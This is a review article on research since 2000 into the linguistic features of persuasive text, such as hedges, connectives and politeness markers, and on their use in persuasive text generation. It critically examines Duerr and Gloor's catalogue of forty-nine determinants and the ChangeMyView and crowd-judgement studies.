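# Linguistic features of persuasive text and their use in text generation since 2000

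## Persuasion, linguistic features and text generation

Persuasive text is writing meant to change what readers believe, how they feel about something, or what they do. Examples include advertisements, campaign speeches, charity appeals and reminders to see the dentist. Philosophers have written about persuasion since ancient Greece, and psychologists have run experiments on it for about a century. Since 2000, computational linguists, who use computer programs to study language, have listed linguistic features (countable properties of wording) that may make a text more convincing, such as how often the writer uses "perhaps", "very", "because", "according to" or "thank you". They have also built programs that write persuasive text, first with hand-written rules and more recently with large language models.

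A word may be listed as persuasive because a theory or grammar book classes it that way, because it appears more often in messages that worked, or because readers changed their minds when an experimenter added it to a message and altered nothing else. Only the experiment shows that the word itself caused the effect.

### What counts as persuasion

Duerr and Gloor (2021), in *Persuasive Natural Language Generation*, a review that collects forty-nine features and tactics, define persuasion as a persuader's intentional attempt to get a persuadee to believe, disbelieve or do something. Petty and Cacioppo (1986), in *The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion*, do not require intent. They define persuasion as any change in attitudes that results from exposure to a communication, where an attitude is a person's general evaluation of someone or something. A fundraising letter that changes no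 reader's attitude therefore counts as persuasion only under Duerr and Gloor's definition, while a weather report that unintentionally puts a reader off sailing counts only under Petty and Cacioppo's.

The communication scholar Miller also includes intent in his definition of persuasion, which appears in *Social representations and interface layout*, a study of organ-donation websites. He counts messages that reinforce a response as well as those that change one, so a rally speech to loyal supporters would qualify.

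The intentional sense of persuasion is more useful for studying text generation. In this sense, persuasion is a deliberate attempt to change a belief, attitude or action through language, whether or not the attempt succeeds. This leaves unclear whose intent counts when a program writes the message. Duerr and Gloor expected a person to edit and send the machine's suggestions and take full responsibility for them. A chatbot that replies on its own has no one editing its messages, so the intent has to come from the people who set its goal.

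Persuasion is closely related to informing, coercing and manipulating. A writer who informs gives the reader facts and leaves the conclusion open. Informing can still overlap with persuasion, because someone has to choose the facts. Gatt and Krahmer (2018), in *Survey of the State of the Art in Natural Language Generation*, imagine two automatic reports of one football match, each written for one team's fans, in which the losing team's report presents the winning goal as lucky. Coercion gives the other person a reason to comply without a reason to agree, as in "sign this or lose your job". Duerr and Gloor nonetheless include threats among their persuasive tactics, with examples from hostage negotiation.

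Manipulation works by deceiving people or bypassing their judgement. *Must Read* (Bozdag, Mehri and colleagues, 2025), a survey of computational research on persuasion, gives the example of an anti-smoking message that falsely warns of irreversible brain damage from a single puff. Word counts would not reveal that the message is manipulative, since a phrase such as "according to" can introduce an invented source as easily as a real one.

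### Ethos, pathos and logos

The oldest scheme still in use comes from Aristotle's *Rhetoric*, which divides the persuasion a speech itself can produce into three kinds. Ethos works through the speaker's character, pathos through the audience's emotions, and logos through the argument's proof or apparent proof.

Aristotle wanted ethos, the speaker's credibility, to come from the speech itself rather than from the speaker's reputation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aristotle's Rhetoric*, the speaker has to display practical intelligence, good character and good will. A speaker who seems intelligent and decent but indifferent to the audience might be withholding the best advice.

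Pathos rests on the observation that people judge differently when friendly than when hostile. Aristotle defined each emotion and worked backwards from the definition to what a speaker should say. Anger, for instance, is a response to an undeserved slight, so a speaker who wants an angry jury describes the case so that the slight is clear. Logos covers both reasoning from examples and the enthymeme, Aristotle's term for deduction from what the audience already accepts.

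Aristotle treated style separately, in the third book, and did not count words, but his scheme still suggests what wording might do. If credibility has to come from the text, thanks can show good will, and hedges can make the writer look honest or merely unsure. A hedge is an expression such as "it seems" that lowers the writer's commitment to a claim. Emotional vocabulary should help only where it makes the reader see the situation as one that calls for the emotion. Connectives such as "because" mark the steps of a proof, but they can also make a sentence that proves nothing look like a proof, which is perhaps a single-word form of apparent proof.

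### Weighing arguments and relying on cues

Modern psychologists distinguish kinds of persuasion by how hard the audience is thinking. By the 1970s, experimenters had tested many properties of speakers, messages and audiences. Nearly every one had increased persuasion in some studies, had no effect in others and reduced it in the rest. Even a speaker's expertise had produced all three results. Petty and Cacioppo developed the elaboration likelihood model to explain these conflicting findings.

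Elaboration is their term for careful thought about the arguments in a message. How much a reader elaborates depends on motivation, such as whether the message affects them, and on ability, which includes having the time, background knowledge and quiet to follow it. A reader with plenty of both takes the central route, weighing the arguments and moving towards or away from the message according to the thoughts they provoke. A reader short of either takes the peripheral route and relies on a cue, such as the speaker's title or the number of arguments. The two routes are the ends of a continuum. Attitudes formed by the central route should last longer, resist counter-arguments better and predict behaviour more reliably.

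The same property of a message can have opposite effects on different readers. In *Psychological Processes Underlying Persuasion*, Petty and Briñol (2008) give the example of a writer who adds weak reasons to a message. Readers who are barely thinking agree more because they count the reasons, while careful readers agree less because they judge the added reasons on their merits.

In *Style Versus Substance*, Sparks and Areni (2008) derived the model's predictions for "powerless" language, a style heavy in hedges, hesitations and tag questions such as "isn't it?". Hurried readers should take the style as a cue that the speaker is unsure and agree less, however strong the arguments are. The style could affect careful readers in two ways. It might bias them, so that they sense doubt and start arguing back, or distract them, so that they begin to wonder about the speaker and lose track of the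 arguments. Distraction would make strong arguments less persuasive and weak ones more persuasive.

To compare hurried and careful reading, they gave 118 business students either five minutes or twenty seconds to read a testimonial of about 600 words for a fictitious computer scanner. Finishing in twenty seconds would require reading about 1,800 words a minute, far too fast to weigh the content. They concluded that the role of style depends partly on the reader's ability to process the details.

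The same reasoning applies to other wording. Petty and Cacioppo say that a message's intelligibility affects readers' ability to process it, so connectives that make a text easier to follow should help strong arguments and expose weak ones. "According to" should reassure a hurried reader almost regardless of the source it introduces, while a careful reader will consider how good the source is. The model does not guarantee any of these predictions.

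Critics of the elaboration likelihood model think it predicts too little. If a hedge can be a cue, a bias or a distraction, a researcher can explain almost any result afterwards by picking the role that fits. Simply Psychology's research summary, *Elaboration Likelihood Model*, includes this objection and also cites a 2015 meta-analysis by Carpenter that pooled 134 effects and broadly supported the model's central prediction. Kruglanski and Thompson (1999) doubted that there are two routes to persuasion. In the early experiments, the arguments were long and complex and the cues were short and simple, so readers may have been responding to difficulty.

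Areni (2003) objects in *The Effects of Structural and Grammatical Variables on Persuasion* that researchers had generally treated argument quality as a convenient tool, calling an argument "strong" because it did well in a pretest or because they judged it so. The model can then predict how a strong argument will fare with a careful reader, but it explains little about which words and structures made the argument strong. Feature lists are one attempt to fill this gap.

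### How to count a feature

The usual measure is density: the number of times a feature occurs, divided by the number of words in the text and multiplied by 100. Dividing by length stops a long text from coming out ahead merely because it is long. Here is a message of exactly forty words, invented for the purpose:

> Thank you for reading this. According to the county, flu was extremely common last winter, so I think you should get a shot. The clinic on the right past the bridge seems best because it is so quiet on Mondays.

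| Family | What it does | In the message | Count | Per 100 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedges | lower commitment to a claim | "I think", "seems" | 2 | 5.0 |
| Amplifiers | raise the degree of a word | "extremely", "so" (quiet) | 2 | 5.0 |
| Connectives | state how clauses or sentences relate | "so" (I think), "because" | 2 | 5.0 |
| Evidence words | point to a source or ground | "According to" | 1 | 2.5 |
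| Politeness markers | show regard for the reader | "Thank you" | 1 | 2.5 |

The flu message has a hedge density of 2 ÷ 40 × 100 = 5.0 per 100 words, which is high. To make a speaker sound powerless, Sparks and Areni used only about 2 per 100 (twelve hedges in a text of about 600 words), along with eighteen verbal hesitations and six tag questions. Density is also unstable in short messages, and adding one "perhaps" to the flu message would raise its hedge density from 5.0 to 7.3.

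The simplest way to count linguistic features is to have a program search for every item on a word list and add up the matches. Word lists take little effort to use, and anyone can check them, but they ignore context. For example, "so" is a connective in "so I think" and an amplifier in "so quiet". If the connective list includes "so", the program counts three connectives in the message instead of two and reports a density of 7.5. If the amplifier list includes it, the program also counts the connective "so" as an amplifier. Leaving "so" off both lists misses one true case of each. A programmer could add a rule that "so" before an adjective or adverb is an amplifier, but that rule would misclassify "so far" when it means "until now".

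"Right" is also ambiguous. Sparks and Areni used "right?" as a tag question, a sign that a speaker is looking for approval, but in the flu message the word is part of the directions to a clinic. Published examples can have the same problem. Duerr and Gloor give "look" as an example of a hedge, which it is in "the figures look sound" but not in "look at the figures".

To measure properties of wording that vary by degree, researchers use rating databases, which score each word for some quality. A program looks up the words of a text and averages their scores. Duerr and Gloor's examples include familiarity, on which "sun" and "dog" score higher than "cortex", and imageability, or how easily a word calls up a picture, on which "hammer" scores higher than "quantum". They also list the Evaluative Lexicon, a tool that scores language for how positive, extreme and emotional it is. Like a word list,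 a plain lookup ignores context, so a word gets the same score in every sentence.

A trained classifier can take the sentence around a word into account. People label a few thousand passages by hand, for example as polite or impolite, and a program learns which patterns of words go with each label. With enough examples, it can learn to distinguish the "so" in "so quiet" from the "so" in "so I think". However, it inherits the labellers' disagreements and may perform poorly on kinds of text that were not in its training data.

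The newest method is to give a language model a text and the definition of a feature, and ask it to mark every instance. No one has to compile a list or label a training set, although a careful researcher will still check a sample by hand. Bozdag and colleagues describe the broader use of language models to score the strength of arguments or spot manipulative rhetoric. They found in 2025 that such systems still struggled to detect and classify persuasive content reliably. They add that language models can themselves be persuaded, which could skew their judgements. This risk seems greater for a verdict like "this argument is strong" than for a count of hedges, because anyone can check the marked words.

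### Three ways of generating text

Natural language generation (NLG) is the automatic production of text. Gatt and Krahmer mostly use the term for programs that turn data into prose. Duerr and Gloor also apply it to language models such as GPT-3, and this wider usage is the one that fits persuasion research today. Duerr and Gloor describe a persuasive NLG system as one that creates messages aimed at a particular user to persuade them to accept a particular argument.

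The oldest method uses rules and templates. When a small earthquake shook the Beverly Hills area in March 2014, a program at the *Los Angeles Times* inserted the time, place and strength into a prewritten text, and the paper published the story within three minutes. More elaborate systems break the job into steps, which Gatt and Krahmer illustrate with heart-rate data from a baby in intensive care. The program selects the important events (three episodes of low heart rate), puts them in order, groups them into sentences, chooses the words, decides how to refer to each thing, and assembles a grammatical sentence reporting three successive episodes "down to 69". The designer of a persuasive system can write rules for hedges and amplifiers at the step where the program chooses words, and for connectives where it joins clauses. The designer then knows exactly why each "perhaps" appears, but has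 to do a lot of work by hand for a system that usually covers one narrow subject.

A second method replaces much of the work done by hand with examples. A program takes many inputs paired with texts that people wrote for them and estimates which content and wording tend to go with which input, often without following the old steps in a fixed order. To learn persuasion, it needs texts that carry some sign of success. Duerr and Gloor list several such collections, including pairs of persuasive and unpersuasive sentences, political speeches with tags where the audience applauded, and arguments from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to change it. A model trained on applause will learn whatever tends to come before it, which may include the rousing last line of a speech, where people clap whether or not they are persuaded.

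Large language models have made task-specific training optional. They learn to predict the next word from an enormous body of text, and are usually then trained to follow instructions. A strategy prompt is an instruction that names the persuasive approach to take. Bozdag and colleagues give two examples addressed to a smoker. The logical appeal lists diseases and gives an estimate of eleven minutes of life lost per cigarette, while the appeal to negative emotion describes the pain of the smoker's family. These models can write on nearly any topic without hand-made features, which Bozdag and colleagues note makes them more capable than the older systems but much harder to interpret. The designer of a rule-based system sets the number of hedges in advance, whereas a researcher who prompts a model has to count them afterwards, and asking for more hedges may well change the arguments too.

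## The catalogue of forty-nine determinants

Duerr and Gloor wrote their review for people who want to build persuasive text generators, and it is a convenient list of what such a generator might vary. They call each item a determinant. The items range from single words, such as "extremely", to whole tactics, such as reminding a hostage-taker of past favours. The term "determinant" implies that each item causes persuasion, but the review offers no evidence of that for most of the wording it lists.

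### Seventy-seven sources

In December 2020 the two authors used a citation-based ranking to pick ten North American journals in experimental and cognitive psychology and ten in artificial intelligence, skipping three (one on child psychology, two on robotics) as irrelevant. They searched each journal's abstracts from 2000 to 2020 for a word such as "persuasion" or "negotiation" together with "NLP", "NLG" or "artificial intelligence". Their table lists hits totalling 844, of which they kept 29. They then searched the works these articles cite and the later works that cite them, which added 48 sources for a total of 77.

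More than 60% of the material came from following citations, probably because of which journals were searched. The search included *Knowledge-Based Systems* and *IEEE Transactions on Fuzzy Systems*, but no journal or conference in computational linguistics, where much of the work that counts persuasive wording is published. The *Journal of Memory and Language* is listed twice, once under psychology and once under computer science, with a different number of hits each time.

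The citation chase recovered some of what the search missed, including a well-known 2016 conference paper on predicting which of two arguments people find more convincing. But the reference list omits *Let's Make Your Request More Persuasive*, a 2019 paper close to the review's exact subject. In it, Yang, Chen and colleagues trained a neural network to estimate how persuasive a crowdfunding request is and to identify its strategies.

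### Four categories from a business article

The categories come from "6 ways to persuade anyone of anything", an article by Jayson DeMers that *Business Insider* ran in July 2016. DeMers advises persuaders to stay confident, argue logically, make the request look good for the other side, choose their words carefully, flatter, and be patient and persistent. Duerr and Gloor turn three of these into categories: logical argumentation, benevolence (the benefit to the other side) and linguistic appropriacy (the choice of words). Their fourth category, trustworthiness, is not among the six as they report them. They attach a psychological theory to each category.

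Benevolence, which has eight determinants, is paired with Leon Festinger's theory of cognitive dissonance. People who notice that two of their beliefs clash feel uncomfortable and try to resolve the clash, for instance by changing one belief or adding a new one that reconciles them. The determinants include scarcity, social proof (what other people do) and spelling out the consequences of an action.

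The fourteen determinants of linguistic appropriacy draw on language expectancy theory, which holds that readers expect certain language in certain situations. According to the theory, writers gain influence by doing better than expected and lose it by breaking social norms.

The twelve logical determinants go with models that treat beliefs as probabilities. Suppose a reader is 80% sure that flu will be common this winter, and 90% sure that a shot is worth getting if flu is common. That reader should be at least 0.8 × 0.9 = 72% sure that a shot is worth getting. If a message makes the reader 95% sure that flu will be common, that minimum rises to about 86%.

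The catalogue lists fifteen determinants under trustworthiness, which it links to Fritz Heider's balance theory. Heider considered three relationships: the reader's attitude to the writer, the reader's attitude to the topic, and the writer's attitude to the topic. The triangle is balanced if all three are positive, or if one is positive and two are negative. A reader who likes a doctor but dislikes the vaccine the doctor recommends is in an unbalanced triangle, and can restore balance by coming to like the vaccine or dislike the doctor.

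These theories might explain why a category matters, but they do little to justify the entries in it. Language expectancy theory, for example, implies that "extremely" makes a text more persuasive to readers who welcome the word and less persuasive to readers who find it out of place, not that the word is persuasive in general. The pairing with Aristotle is also strange. The review links pathos to the reader's attitude towards the persuader and ethos to word choice, but Aristotle used "ethos" to mean a favourable view of the speaker.

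### Where the five feature families fall

| Entry in the review | Category | Definition, in paraphrase | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedges | Logical argumentation | express uncertainty, hesitation or indirectness | seem, tend, look, believe |
| Amplifiers | Linguistic appropriacy | increase intensity, show precision or express certainty | extremely |
| Downtoners | Linguistic appropriacy | reduce the strength of an expression or voice doubt | slightly, somewhat, almost |
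| Connectives | Logical argumentation | link clauses and sentences explicitly | moreover, on the other hand |
| Evidence words | Linguistic appropriacy | tendency to approve or disapprove of something | according to |
| Politeness marks | Trustworthiness | make the hearer feel positive | I appreciate, nice work |

The catalogue splits families of related determinants across categories. "Seem" and "somewhat" can both express doubt, but the first counts as logic and the second as word choice. Linking words are divided even further. Besides connectives, there are separate entries for causal cohesion ("because"), logical operators ("if–then"), comparative connectives ("more than") and exemplifications ("for instance"), spread over three categories, so a program that scored a message on all forty-nine determinants would count one "because" twice.

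Classifying hedges under logic makes some sense on the probability model, since "the clinic seems safe" presents a premise as less than certain. But on that model a hedge should weaken the conclusion, which is odd for an item on a list of things that make text persuasive. Like most of the word-level entries, the entry on hedges does not specify whether to use more of the feature or less, which someone programming a generator needs to know.

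### What stands behind the entries

Every entry cites a source, but the sources for linguistic appropriacy are a problem. Five of its fourteen entries (amplifiers, downtoners, emphatics, evidence words and indefinite pronouns) cite *A Comprehensive Grammar of the English Language* by Quirk, Greenbaum, Leech and Svartvik (1985). Four more cite databases of word ratings or word frequencies. The entry for hypernymy (how general or specific a word is) cites WordNet, an electronic dictionary that links words by meaning, such as "car" to "machine".

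None of these works measures persuasion, but Duerr and Gloor cite the grammar as an example of psychological research on the subject. Some entries have a second reference, which seldom helps. The one for familiarity is an article on speech interfaces, and the one for meaningfulness is an article on a chatbot for learners of English.

Three of the remaining four entries rest on research into readability, text comprehension and essay tutoring. The last is open-ended questions, which should make a message less aggressive. Its source is a negotiation paper by Sinaceur and Tiedens about when and why expressing anger is effective.

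The tactics have better support. For several of them, the catalogue cites the psychologist Robert Cialdini, whose six principles of influence, as Bozdag and colleagues note, draw on decades of research. The catalogue places two of the six in each of three categories: scarcity and social proof under benevolence, consistency and reciprocation (as "favors/debts") under logic, and authority and liking (apparently as "empathy") under trustworthiness. Among the main word families, hedges have the most relevant source, a study comparing arguments that changed a view with arguments that did not on the Reddit forum ChangeMyView.

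Several definitions do not fit their entries. The review defines emphatics as pronouns such as "myself" and "herself". These can be emphatic, as in "I wrote it myself", but corpus linguists generally use the term for words like "really". *Appendix C — Linguistic Features*, the linguist Elen Le Foll's list of features to count in corpora, lists emphatics, amplifiers, hedges and downtoners separately from ordinary adverbs. A programmer who followed the review's definition would count "herself" in "she hurt herself" as an emphatic and miss "really".

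The review defines evidence words as words that express approval or disapproval, but its example, "according to", expresses neither. It defines meaningfulness as the number of different words in a text, which is lexical diversity. Its example, that "people" is related to many more words than "abbess", concerns associations between words, and the definition that would suit this example appears under imageability. The politeness entry cites a 2013 paper by Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and colleagues, but the reference list includes only a 2012 paper by the same researcher.

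The paper's counts are inconsistent. The introduction to the logical determinants gives their number as fourteen, the table beneath it defines eleven, and the closing summary lists twelve. The twelfth is "Odd Numbers", which the paper never explains. It may refer to the negotiating tactic of asking for an unrounded sum, such as $4,875, to make the figure look calculated. The total of forty-nine (8 + 14 + 12 + 15) includes this entry, so the catalogue defines only forty-eight determinants. The number of datasets also differs, with seventeen in the text and fifteen in the table.

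Most of these slips matter little to a reader in a hurry, but they cause problems for a programmer because someone has to turn each entry into a word list or a labelling instruction. For example, "tendency to approve or disapprove" would produce a completely different list from "according to".

### Grammars, metadiscourse and essay scores

Most of the word-level entries come from older lists made for other purposes. Quirk and colleagues, for example, divided adverbs of degree into amplifiers and downtoners as part of a description of English grammar. Amplifiers include maximizers ("completely"), which mark the top of a scale, and boosters ("very"), which mark a high point on it. Downtoners come in four kinds: approximators ("almost"), compromisers ("more or less"), diminishers ("slightly") and minimizers ("hardly").

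The finer division matters for persuasion because some downtoners soften a claim and others deny it. A train described as "slightly late" is late, but one described as "almost late" is on time. A single measure of downtoner density counts both kinds together.

Corpus linguists used such classes to compare kinds of text. *Styles of stance in English* divides the words that convey a writer's certainty, doubt or feeling into twelve categories, including hedges and emphatics. Doubt adverbs, doubt verbs and doubt adjectives each have their own category, so the review's "seem" and "believe" would probably count as doubt verbs rather than hedges. The study measures how often each category occurs in each text, then uses cluster analysis, a statistical procedure, to group texts with similar profiles. The groups show which styles of stance exist and in which situations people use them, but the method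 does not involve asking readers whether they agreed.

The applied linguist Ken Hyland came closer to persuasion in *Metadiscourse* (2005). Metadiscourse is wording that guides readers through a text or conveys the writer's attitude, as distinct from the subject matter. Hyland's categories include hedges, boosters, transitions (roughly, connectives), code glosses such as "for instance", and evidentials such as "according to", which refer to information from another text. Hyland's definition of evidentials would have suited the review much better than its own. The review does not cite Hyland, but its entry for connectives cites a 1994 article by Longo on metadiscourse in persuasion.

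Coh-Metrix seems to be the largest influence on the catalogue. Graesser, McNamara and colleagues introduced this program in 2004 to measure text properties that affect comprehension. It labels each word's part of speech, looks words up in databases, compares neighbouring sentences, and reports more than 200 measures. Eleven of the forty-nine determinants match these measures: familiarity, imageability, meaningfulness, word frequency, hypernymy, lexical overlap, temporal, causal and spatial cohesion, connectives, and logical operators.

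One version of lexical overlap is the share of neighbouring sentence pairs that have a noun in common. A text of five sentences has four neighbouring pairs, and if three of them share a noun, the score is 0.75. The forty-word flu message in the previous section has three sentences, and neither of its two pairs shares a noun, so it scores 0, although readers can easily see why it mentions a clinic after a shot.

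Researchers then applied the measures to essay scoring. McNamara, Crossley and Roscoe, in *Natural language processing in an intelligent writing strategy tutoring system*, tested whether such measures predict the marks people give essays, in order to improve feedback in the tutoring program Writing Pal. Crossley, Kyle and colleagues, in *Linguistic microfeatures to predict L2 writing proficiency*, did the same for 480 essays by second-language writers and included features of rhetorical style. The review lists both Coh-Metrix and Writing Pal as tools for persuasive text generation.

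An essay's mark is a poor measure of its persuasiveness, since an examiner can give full marks to an argument for school uniforms and still oppose uniforms. The cohesion measures also have a mixed record as predictors of marks. In *Linguistic Features of Writing Quality*, none of 26 Coh-Metrix measures of cohesion distinguished high-rated from low-rated essays. The best predictors were the number of words before the main verb, the variety of the vocabulary and word frequency.

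### The authors' limits and their nine writers

Duerr and Gloor acknowledge that they covered mainly two decades and a selection of top journals, that following citations may have brought in weaker sources, and that they cannot guarantee the framework is complete or will succeed. They also say that no determinant is enough on its own, and that one that works in one setting may not work in another. Some influences, such as the reader's mood or surroundings, are not in the text.

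The paper ends with three research questions: how to theorise successful persuasion by a text generator, how a designer should implement and combine the determinants, and which tools and datasets contribute most to training. It does state that the field needs a clear understanding of how the forty-nine determinants influence generated messages, but the second question rests on the assumption that they work.

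For *What Makes a Message Persuasive?* (2021), Duerr, Lange and Gloor interviewed nine writers over Zoom in February and March of that year, including a diplomat, a private investigator and a marketing manager. They classed four of the nine as professional-level persuasive writers. Each writer received a draft email of about 180 words, either applying for a loan or asking for a promotion, and tried to make it more persuasive while thinking aloud. The professional-level writers took 19 minutes on average, and the others took about 31.

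Much of the editing concerned the recipient and the order of the content. One writer changed the greeting to "dear" to sound more formal, one moved the business plan to where it would strengthen the argument, and one drew attention away from a sick daughter so that the request would not become personal. The professional-level writers were more likely to adjust the tone to the recipient's authority, mirror the recipient's style and add arguments that mattered only to that recipient. Several writers worried about politeness and formality. None of the remarks quoted in the paper mentions adding or removing a hedge, an amplifier or a connective.

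Duerr and colleagues conclude that a text generator persuades by matching the recipient's formality, emotionality and comprehensiveness in a structured, logical text. This idea is more promising than a list because it makes the right amount of any feature depend on the reader. But they never sent the edited emails to a banker or a boss, so only the writers themselves judged whether the emails were persuasive.

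They also conclude that people and AI complement each other, and that software speeds up writers by checking tone, formality and length. This is a design proposal rather than a finding, because no writer used such software in the exercise. The researchers collected the writers' difficulties and matched them with techniques from published papers.

### Classifying strategies instead of words

Instead of listing words, other researchers labelled the purpose of each sentence. An influential example is the Persuasion for Good corpus of 2019, in which one person tries to persuade another to donate to charity. According to *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026), it contains 1,017 conversations, 300 of them with labels for ten strategies. Duerr and Gloor include the corpus in their table of datasets but do not adopt its strategies. Some of these strategies, such as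 giving information about the donation, suit only that task.

In *Weakly-Supervised Hierarchical Models for Predicting Persuasive Strategies in Good-faith Textual Requests*, Chen and Yang (2021) chose eight categories intended to transfer from one setting to another. All eight have at least a rough counterpart in the older catalogue.

| Strategy | What a sentence might do | Nearest determinant |
|---|---|---|
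| Commitment | mention having just lent to the same borrower | Consistency |
| Emotion | express desperation | Emotionality |
| Politeness | thank the reader | Politeness marks |
| Reciprocity | promise to repay or to help someone else later | Favors/debts |
| Scarcity | stress that time is running out | Scarcity |
| Credibility | point to loans already repaid | Authority |
| Evidence | state a concrete fact about the situation | Reason |
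| Impact | explain what the money will pay for | Outcome |

Of the five main word families, only politeness has its own category here. The "Evidence" category differs from the family of evidence words, since one of its examples states that there are two pizza restaurants nearby without naming a source. The strategies also cover appeals that a word list would miss. For example, a person who writes that they have not eaten for two days is stressing urgency without using a word that means "urgent".

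Labelling sentences by their purpose is less reliable than counting words such as "because", since people disagree about what a sentence is for. Chen and Yang collected about 108,000 requests from the lending site Kiva and from two Reddit forums, one for borrowing money and one for asking strangers for a free pizza. Four assistants labelled a sample sentence by sentence. Their average agreement for each of the three sources was between 0.54 and 0.62, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

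They then trained a model on a small number of these labels and an easily obtained outcome for every request, either whether it succeeded or how many people lent. The model's best scores for identifying strategies were 59 out of 100 on Kiva, 58 on the pizza forum and 76 on the borrowing forum, on a measure that penalises both misses and false alarms.

To see what drove success, Chen and Yang looked at how much weight the model gave each kind of information when predicting outcomes. Content had more weight than strategy on all three sites. Among the strategies, reciprocity, commitment, scarcity and impact had the most weight, and they suggest that superficial strategies may influence people in online forums more than strategies that require deeper analysis do. Their own classification does not support this very well, because it counts impact as requiring deeper analysis, and politeness and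 emotion, which it counts as superficial, had low weights.

A bigger problem with interpreting these weights is that they come from a model that predicts outcomes poorly. On the pizza forum, where 30.1% of requests succeed, the best model predicted the outcome correctly 67.8% of the time. Always guessing "no pizza" would be right about 70% of the time, if the test requests resemble the rest. Predicting outcomes was not the model's main purpose, but with accuracy this low, we can't learn much from its weights about why strangers buy each other pizza.

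Bozdag and colleagues describe two later taxonomies. One has forty techniques under thirteen strategies, divided into ethical and unethical, and the other has twenty-two techniques found in memes. They conclude that the field still has no unified framework because the categories depend so heavily on context. The ethical division adds a distinction missing from the older catalogue, which lists both threats and politeness under trustworthiness.

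Rogiers, Noels and colleagues (2024), in *Persuasion with Large Language Models*, organise their survey around six properties of the whole system that can affect how persuasive it is: whether it holds a conversation, how large the model is, whether users know that an AI wrote the text, how the prompt is designed, whether the system uses personal data, and whether it uses authoritative language. Only the last directly concerns wording.

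## How the effect of wording is measured

Researchers have four main ways to test whether a listed feature affects readers. They compare texts that succeeded with texts that failed, ask people which of two arguments is more convincing, estimate a feature's effect statistically from existing texts, or edit a text and give the versions to different readers at random. Random assignment gives the strongest evidence that wording caused the result, and comparing successful and failed texts gives the weakest. Even careful experimenters, however, can rarely change one feature of a text without changing something else.

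### Winners and losers on ChangeMyView

Much of the comparison work uses the Reddit forum ChangeMyView, where posters must explain their view in at least 500 characters and respond to the people who challenge it. When a reply changes their mind, they answer it with a delta (the character Δ) and explain what changed. The delta is a useful measure because the person whose view changed gives it to a particular reply, but it is only a public statement made at the time and does not show whether the new view lasted.

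For *Winning Arguments* (2016), Tan, Niculae and colleagues collected discussions from Reddit's ChangeMyView forum from January 2013 to August 2015. Posters there are willing to reconsider their views, but about 70% of those in busy discussions awarded no delta, the mark for a reply that changed their view.

Replies that win deltas address different people and different topics, so simply averaging them would mix the effect of wording with the effect of the subject. Tan and colleagues therefore matched each winner with a loser from the same discussion, where both writers had tried to change the same person's mind about the same opinion. From the available losers, they picked the one whose opening reply had the highest Jaccard similarity to the winner's:

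J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Here A and B are the sets of distinct words in the two replies, excluding stopwords (common words such as "the" and "of"). If one reply uses "speed", "limit", "driver", "accident" and "insurance", and the other uses "speed", "limit", "driver" and "highway", they share three of six distinct words, so their score is 0.5.

The pairs were meant to hold content roughly constant so that differences in wording would stand out, but the replies in a pair could still make different arguments. In one published pair, both replies oppose letting drivers choose their own speed. The losing reply is about how courts would decide who was at fault in an accident, and the winning one is about coming up fast behind a slow car on the highway. The poster may have responded more to the argument than to its wording.

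Tan and colleagues left out discussions with fewer than ten challengers and opening replies of fewer than 50 words, many of which only ask for clarification. This gave them 3,456 pairs for training and 807 later pairs for testing. The task was to pick the winner in each pair, so guessing would be right half the time.

Choosing the longer text was right about 60% of the time for opening replies and 66% for everything the challenger wrote in the exchange. The second figure may partly reflect reverse causation, since a poster who finds a challenger interesting keeps replying, which gives the challenger more to answer.

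Winning replies also had more links and used calmer words, according to a database that rates words from calm ("librarian") to exciting ("terrorism"). A smaller share of their content words appeared in the original post, but their stopwords matched it more closely. Measures of overlap with the post were the best predictors, and a model using only these measures picked the winning reply about 65% of the time. Low overlap in content words may mean that the winning reply raised something the poster had not considered, which would be a difference in substance more than style.

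### The length confound

Winning replies contained more hedges too. They also contained more examples, question marks, positive words and negative words, because a longer text has more of nearly everything. Length is a confound here: it varies together with the feature and may be the real reason for the result, or may stand in for it. Two invented replies show how a raw count can mislead:

| | Winning reply | Losing reply |
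|---|---|---|
| Words | 300 | 200 |
| Hedges | 6 | 5 |
| Hedges per 100 words | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| Hedges in the first 200 words, if evenly spread | 4 | 5 |

By raw count, the winner hedges more. By density, the loser does.

To check for this problem, Tan and colleagues cut the longer opening reply in each pair down to the length of the shorter one. Length then predicted the winner no better than chance. Links, calm words and low overlap in content words were still associated with winning, and the overlap measures predicted the winner almost as well as before. The difference in hedges was no longer significant. Winning replies had more positive words than losing ones at full length, but fewer after the cut.

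Cutting a reply also removes part of the argument. If a writer states the case firmly and adds the qualifications at the end, the cut removes most of the hedges. Tan and colleagues warn that a feature may matter even if it no longer shows a difference in this test, so their result doesn't settle whether hedges have an effect. But they also measured each word category relative to length, and hedge density does not appear among the features that differed significantly.

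A later analysis of the same forum gives real averages that resemble the invented ones. Dambanemuya, Romero and Horvát (2023), in *Emergent Influence Networks in Good-Faith Online Discussions*, report that successful challengers used 8.0 hedges in 441 words on average, and their matched rivals 5.7 in 305. Dividing the averages gives about 1.8 hedges per 100 words for the winners and 1.9 for the losers. (This is not quite the same as averaging each writer's density, but the gap is so small that it gives no support to advice to hedge more.)

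Equalising length does not remove other confounds. In discussions with at least ten challengers, the first two were three times as likely to win a delta as the tenth. People who posted many challenges also won more often, but their success rate did not rise as they gained experience. One explanation is that they argued well from the start. If people who argue well also hedge carefully, hedges will correlate with winning even if they have no persuasive effect.

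Dambanemuya and colleagues also found that winners had sent more replies relative to the number they received, even before the delta. Adding this ratio to the language measures improved the best model's predictions by about 8%.

Both teams say that their results do not establish causes. Dambanemuya and colleagues misreport the earlier study as finding that similar language predicts success, when for content words it found the opposite. Their own data agree with the original finding. On average, 24.5% of the words in a winning reply also appear in the post, compared with 28.5% in a losing reply.

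### Asking a crowd which argument convinces

Crowd workers can compare any two arguments, even where no one awards deltas. Habernal and Gurevych (2016), in *Which argument is more convincing?*, took short arguments from two debate websites and paired each one with others on the same side of the same question, so that workers would be less tempted to vote for their own opinion. Five paid workers judged each of the 16,927 pairs, choosing one argument or calling the two equal, and wrote a reason for their choice.

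Both arguments in one pair support compulsory physical education in schools. The first is poorly spelled, has four exclamation marks, and includes the claim that a lack of exercise caused 112,000 deaths. The second includes insults about the children of rich parents. Four of the five workers preferred the first, mostly because it used statistics or discussed health. The fifth called them equal because neither cited evidence.

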